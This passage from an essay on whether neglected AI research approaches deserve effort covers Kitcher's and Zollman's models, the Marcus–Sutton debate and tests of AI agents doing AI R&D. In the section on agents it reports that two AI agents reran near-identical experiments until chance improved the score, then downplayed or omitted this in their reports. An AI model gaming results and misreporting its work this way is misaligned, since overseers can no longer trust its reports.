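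Only about 1% of the papers scored above 33. But Ke and colleagues found no clear break between ordinary papers and late ones, so they reject the view that late recognition is a freak event. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a method now common in statistics rose sharply in 2002, and those of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide did so in 2007, after physicists had learned to isolate graphene. Among the 1,000 most extreme cases, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. Neural networks fit this pattern, since psychologists and physicists did much to revive them.

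The study cannot give the odds of a comeback because it left out papers that had never been cited, which were 36% of the database. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) does estimate the odds for medicine. About one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years later became a Sleeping Beauty.

That figure is probably too low for a whole approach to AI, because most ignored papers never had a working product or a group developing them. It is hard to say how much too low. Counting papers can also exaggerate the number of comebacks. In physics, Ke and colleagues found that the top cases fell into a few topics with very similar histories, so many revived papers may represent only a few revived ideas.

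### Why a long shot can deserve some researchers

An approach's low odds of success aren't enough to decide how much to spend on it, because adding one more person to the most promising approach may achieve almost nothing. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can look for the structure of an important molecule in two ways. They all agree that one method is more promising, so they all use it, and the problem remains unsolved.

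In the first version of his model, the early researchers on a method achieve the most and each later one adds less. If n people work on it, its chance of success is

p (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances simply add up. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the favourite is

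n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In another invented example, 100 researchers are divided between a favourite with p₁ = 0.6 and a long shot with p₂ = 0.1, and k = 0.05. The best split puts 68 on the favourite and 32 on the long shot, which gives a 66% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone works on the favourite.

The hundredth person on the favourite adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on the long shot adds 0.49. Even if the long shot's p were only 1%, its first researcher would add more than twice as much as the favourite's hundredth. This is why it can be worthwhile to put a few people on an approach that is unlikely to succeed. But this depends on having plenty of researchers. With only 20, the best allocation under the same formula is to have all of them work on the favourite.

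A small group is a worse bet if a method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second version, the chance of success rises slowly with the first few people, then faster, and then levels off. If the long shot needs 50 people to reach its full 10% chance, a group of 25 has a 5% chance but a group of five has only 0.28%, so each of the five contributes about a quarter as much as each of the 25. Finding a better learning rule might take a handful of people, whereas training a large interpretable language model takes many more.

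Kitcher also points out that selfish researchers may divide the work better than high-minded ones, because a neglected method leaves fewer people to share the prize with. In the 100-person example, this incentive is too weak. If all 100 work on the favourite, each has a 0.60% chance of making the discovery, while someone who switched to the long shot alone would have a 0.49% chance, so nobody switches, even though the group would gain if someone did. With 200 people, each person's chance on the favourite falls to 0.3%, and some would switch. In a smaller field, a funder who wants the long shot tried would have to pay someone to try it.

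Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object that these results are fragile. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two of Kitcher's main assumptions leads to quite different behaviour. The most obvious practical problem is that nobody knows p or k in advance. In 1970 most AI researchers would have put p for neural networks close to zero, and the formula would then have assigned no one to work on them.

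The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how long a group should keep trying more than one method. In his 2010 model, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods looks better and learns from the results. One method succeeds in 50% of attempts and the other in 49.9%. Over 1,000 attempts, the better method averages one extra success, while luck typically shifts the total by about 16. Everyone can therefore drop the better method after a bad run, and once nobody uses it, there are no new results to show that it is better.

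In Zollman's simulations, groups did better when each scientist heard from only two neighbours than when everyone heard everything, because an unlucky result reached fewer people. Making the scientists stubborn also helped. But groups of scientists who were both isolated and stubborn often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Diversity was useful only if it lasted long enough for a fair test and then ended. Cyc, with a committed team working largely in private, resembles the isolated and stubborn groups.

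*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that hearing less helps only under some settings of the model, so the model is a poor guide for arranging a real research community. Zollman's historical example, the largely correct theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, also has problems. In the usual story, researchers abandoned the theory after a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already given up the theory. The popular story about *Perceptrons* has much the same flaw, because it blames the book for a decline that had already begun.

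### Marcus, Sutton and the narrowing of AI research

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in effect applies the argument from precedent to symbolic AI, which he thinks deserves a second look. He wants hybrid systems in which neural networks learn from data and symbols handle explicit reasoning, not another Cyc. His examples include AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, a technique from the early days of symbolic AI. He also cites a 2021 contest on the computer game NetHack, in which the best hand-written program scored about three times as much as the best neural network.

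Symbolic AI is an awkward example of neglect because it was favoured and well funded for decades. The case is stronger for hybrids of symbolic AI and neural networks than for hand-written logic, since Cyc and the Fifth Generation project hardly tested hybrids.

Richard Sutton drew the opposite lesson in a 2019 essay. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but that the general methods of learning and search overtook those programs as computing became cheaper. Sutton can cite AlphaGo as support as easily as Marcus can, because its search makes good use of computing power and needs few hand-written rules about strategy.

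The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that successful networks contain plenty of human design. Shared weights are one example. The group in Lugano recognized digits without them, but it trained its network on distorted images, using the human knowledge that a tilted 7 is still a 7. So the group had moved some human knowledge from the network's design into the training data.

Sutton's argument is about knowledge that people put in by hand, and a model can be readable without much of that. A weight-sparse transformer gets all its knowledge from data, so his lesson would count against it only if forcing most weights to zero became a greater handicap as models grew. Steerling's list of 33,000 concepts is closer to what he warns about, although its unnamed concepts leave room for things nobody thought to list. In a 2025 interview, Sutton also predicted that systems that learn from their own experience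 would overtake today's favourite, language models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote.

Many researchers also have doubts about the currently favoured approach. AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, devoted one of the 17 chapters in its report on the future of AI research to the diversity of research approaches (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and surveyed 475 others (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. More than 60% thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

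These opinions date from 2024 and early 2025, before the latest models. They may also be wrong, as most researchers' expectations about neural networks were in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. The survey shows that many people would welcome alternatives, but it isn't evidence that a particular alternative will work.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI papers posted online and found that their diversity had stopped growing. Companies' research was less varied than that of universities but more influential, and it specialised in methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. In 2021 industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion, so companies' preferences matter a great deal. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* links the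 study to fears that research is following the interests of a few large companies. One of the twelve researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) compared neural networks to a newly discovered hammer and added that "most things are not nails", suggesting that neural networks do not suit most problems.

Narrowing can be a sensible response to success, because a field that has found something that works should put most of its people on it. A count of topics also cannot show whether the missing ones were any good. But in Kitcher's model, the case for some long shots gets stronger as a field grows, because each researcher added to the favourite contributes less than the one before. AI research is now enormous, so it could support quite a few long shots without slowing the favourite much.

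### Whether AI agents can test neglected ideas

Long shots would be much cheaper if AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could do the experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this that the research group Epoch AI ran in October. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training method for language models. It compared their work with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that method or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost about $9,000 at the $3 an hour assumed for Steerling.

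On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method also slowed training. After accounting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then played this down in their reports or left it out.

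Newer models already had information about the human method and still fell short. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to build it, got several poor results and stopped. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did much the same with backpropagation in 1981. So if an agent reports that a neglected idea has failed, the agent may be at fault.

Such a report would be weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 idea in 20 is good, and that an agent gets a good idea to work 30% of the time but claims success for 20% of the bad ones. A report of failure would lower the chance that the idea is good from 5% to 4.4%, and a report of success would raise it to only 7.3%. An expert would have to check every result, but a neglected approach gets little of experts' time.

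Other tests from 2026 found similar limits. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies based on unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Prime Intellect set agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, from a baseline of 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. The best of them closed part of the gap, but every successful ingredient resembled something already in the literature. This is less of a drawback for neglected approaches, which often have a backlog of published ideas that nobody has had time to combine or tune. Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 zip code network also came from published ideas.

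Agents are also improving fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks that research done by AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

Faster research won't help a neglected approach catch up if it speeds up the favoured approach just as much. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities. Neglected approaches will benefit only if somebody decides to have agents run experiments on them and experts check the results.
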